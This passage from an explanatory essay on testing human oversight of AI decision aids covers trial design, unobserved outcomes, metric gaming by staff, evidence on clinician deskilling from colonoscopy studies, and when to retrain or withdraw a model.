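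| Design | Chance of following the advice when they disagree | Extra offers per 100 cases with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Each manager sees advice in half of their cases | 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 20 |
| One manager always sees advice, the other never does | 0.2 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8 | 32 |

Both designs show advice in half of all cases, but the first would lead the company to expect 20 extra offers per hundred from full use of the system, which would actually produce 32.

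A trial can also overestimate the effect of warnings. Raji and Liu consider a person who can respond to only so many warnings and follows fewer of them as more arrive, so a trial that shows half of the warnings would exaggerate the effect of showing them all. They also model a person who loses trust after seeing mistakes. If people behave this way, a trial of an inaccurate early version would be a poor guide to how they will treat a better one.

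Raji and Liu used the Dane County data to simulate several judges who behaved according to these models. Changing how the trial distributed scores among the judges altered the estimated effect on decisions by up to ten times for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. The simulation assumes that judges behave in these ways, so it doesn't prove that the real judge did. The researchers who ran the trial had looked for effects of one case on another and found no significant ones. Raji and Liu reply that this check couldn't have detected the problem, because it only rearranged the order of the cases and left the overall share of cases with a score unchanged.

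They suggest randomising by decision-maker as well as by case, so that some people see advice more often than others. This needs a fair number of people, and the company has only one manager. Even with two, it couldn't separate the effect of the advice from the differences between the managers. It could instead show the advice for whole months chosen at random, though the manager's habits might carry over from one month to the next.

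The same kind of experiment can compare forms of advice, such as alerts and recommendations. The company should also look at later decisions, since chess players did worse on later moves after the AI had shown them a move. Any trial can also make people unusually careful. Liu and colleagues note that doctors who know they are in a study may pay more attention to a tool than they normally would.

### Following outcomes that nobody can see

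The company ultimately wants to know whether the decisions were good for its customers and its profits, but it never sees what would have happened if it had acted differently. The same problem arose with the defendants whom the bail judges detained. Liu and colleagues describe it in lending, where a bank doesn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Checking a model only against the people an organisation approved can therefore give a misleading picture of its accuracy for everyone else.

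Where either option is reasonable, the most reliable solution is to block some overrides at random, as the car-parts retailer did. The phone company could block a random half of the manager's attempts to replace a discount with a call. Suppose that 30% of customers leave after the call and 39% after the discount. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the company would need about 434 customers in each group. At 50 attempted overrides a month, that would take almost a year and a half.

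Many organisations can't do this. It would be wrong, for example, to jail defendants at random to improve an estimate. These organisations can sometimes compare decision-makers who received similar cases by chance, as the bail researchers did, but the answers are likely to be less certain.

The choice of outcome also matters. If the company counts only departures within three months, a manager who gives away expensive handsets will appear to perform very well. Liu and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They also cite child welfare research in which caseworkers altered an algorithm's inputs to get the result they wanted. The company should therefore be wary of paying the manager a bonus for catching planted errors, because the bonus would reward rejecting anything doubtful.

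### Switching the system off

A manager who works well with the scores may no longer be able to choose offers without them. The company can test this by hiding the system's output and giving the manager new cases for which colleagues have already agreed on the answers. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) also recommends measuring a person's own understanding with the AI off. It points out that a person's result depends heavily on which tasks they get, so the test needs many tasks. The test also needs a baseline from before the company introduced the system.

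Gan and Gan suggest testing the same person with and without the system, and testing the system alone. If the person and the system have independent evidence and the person uses both properly, the squares of their separate d′ scores should add up to the square of their joint score. A manager with a d′ of 1.5 and a system with a d′ of 2 should reach 2.5 together, because 1.5² + 2² = 2.5². If the manager scores only 2.1 with the system, the review adds little, either because the two rely on much the same information or because the manager is deferring to the system.

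The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths but used it only on some days. The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

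Before they started using the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when working without it, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The doctors may have become less attentive without the AI's prompts, but the study can't establish this because it wasn't randomised. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors were busier and may have been seeing different patients. The detection rate also fell most at the two centres where it had started highest, so part of the fall could be regression to the mean. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in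 25.3% of patients, below the rate before they had any AI. That difference could be chance, but it is also consistent with the later patients having fewer adenomas.

A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they used the AI and 27.2% after it was removed, not a significant change. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because it appeared while doctors were still using AI on other days. But the Norwegian trial used a different measure from the Polish study, and some of its less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase.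 *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study and treats that evidence as an early signal.

If the Polish effect is real, it also affects randomised trials. Budzyń and colleagues point out that a trial which switches AI on and off compares doctors using AI with doctors whose unaided work AI has already made worse, so it exaggerates AI's benefit. Raji and Liu describe the same problem in decisions about defendants.

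An organisation that depends on people to take over from an automated system can require them to practise. US rules require reactor operators to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role each quarter to keep an active licence, and airline pilots to have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. The phone company could have the manager choose offers for 30 customers a month before seeing any scores. Practice may matter most when the system is good. In a simulation by Gan and Gan, an organisation with an excellent automated checker caught 99.3% of errors while the checker worked but only 21.5% when it first failed, because staff had stopped practising. With a weaker checker, the organisation caught 86.8% and 75.0%. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and don't describe any real workplace.

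### Acting on the results

The company should decide what each result would lead to before it runs the tests, or it will be tempted to explain away the bad ones. For example, it might require the manager to catch 80% of planted errors in handset offers. Catching 70 out of 100 would then be a clear failure, since the top of the confidence interval is 78%. Catching 14 out of 20 would be inconclusive, and the company would need to run a longer test.

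| What the tests find | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| The manager catches errors with ten minutes per file, but not at the normal pace | Redesign the job, with fewer cases or the evidence on the same screen |
| The manager has enough time but keeps missing one kind of error | Retrain the manager with real examples, then test again with new ones |
| The manager's review doesn't improve outcomes for a type of case, and mistakes there are cheap and reversible | Automate that type of case and audit a sample |
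| The advice does no better than a simple rule, or serious errors still get through after redesign and retraining | Withdraw the system |

Before automating a type of case, the company should check that its test was large enough to detect a worthwhile benefit from human review. A small trial may find no significant difference even when review helps. The company should also keep testing after the change, because customers' behaviour can shift away from the patterns in the model's training data.

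Withdrawing a model depends on having people who can do the work. Gan and Gan give an example in which staff lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect. To stay above the required standard throughout, staff would need to start 37% above it. If the phone company's manager has fallen below the standard, the company should begin retraining well before it switches the model off. If the model is already doing serious harm, the company should switch it off immediately and either suspend the offers or use a simple rule while the manager practises.
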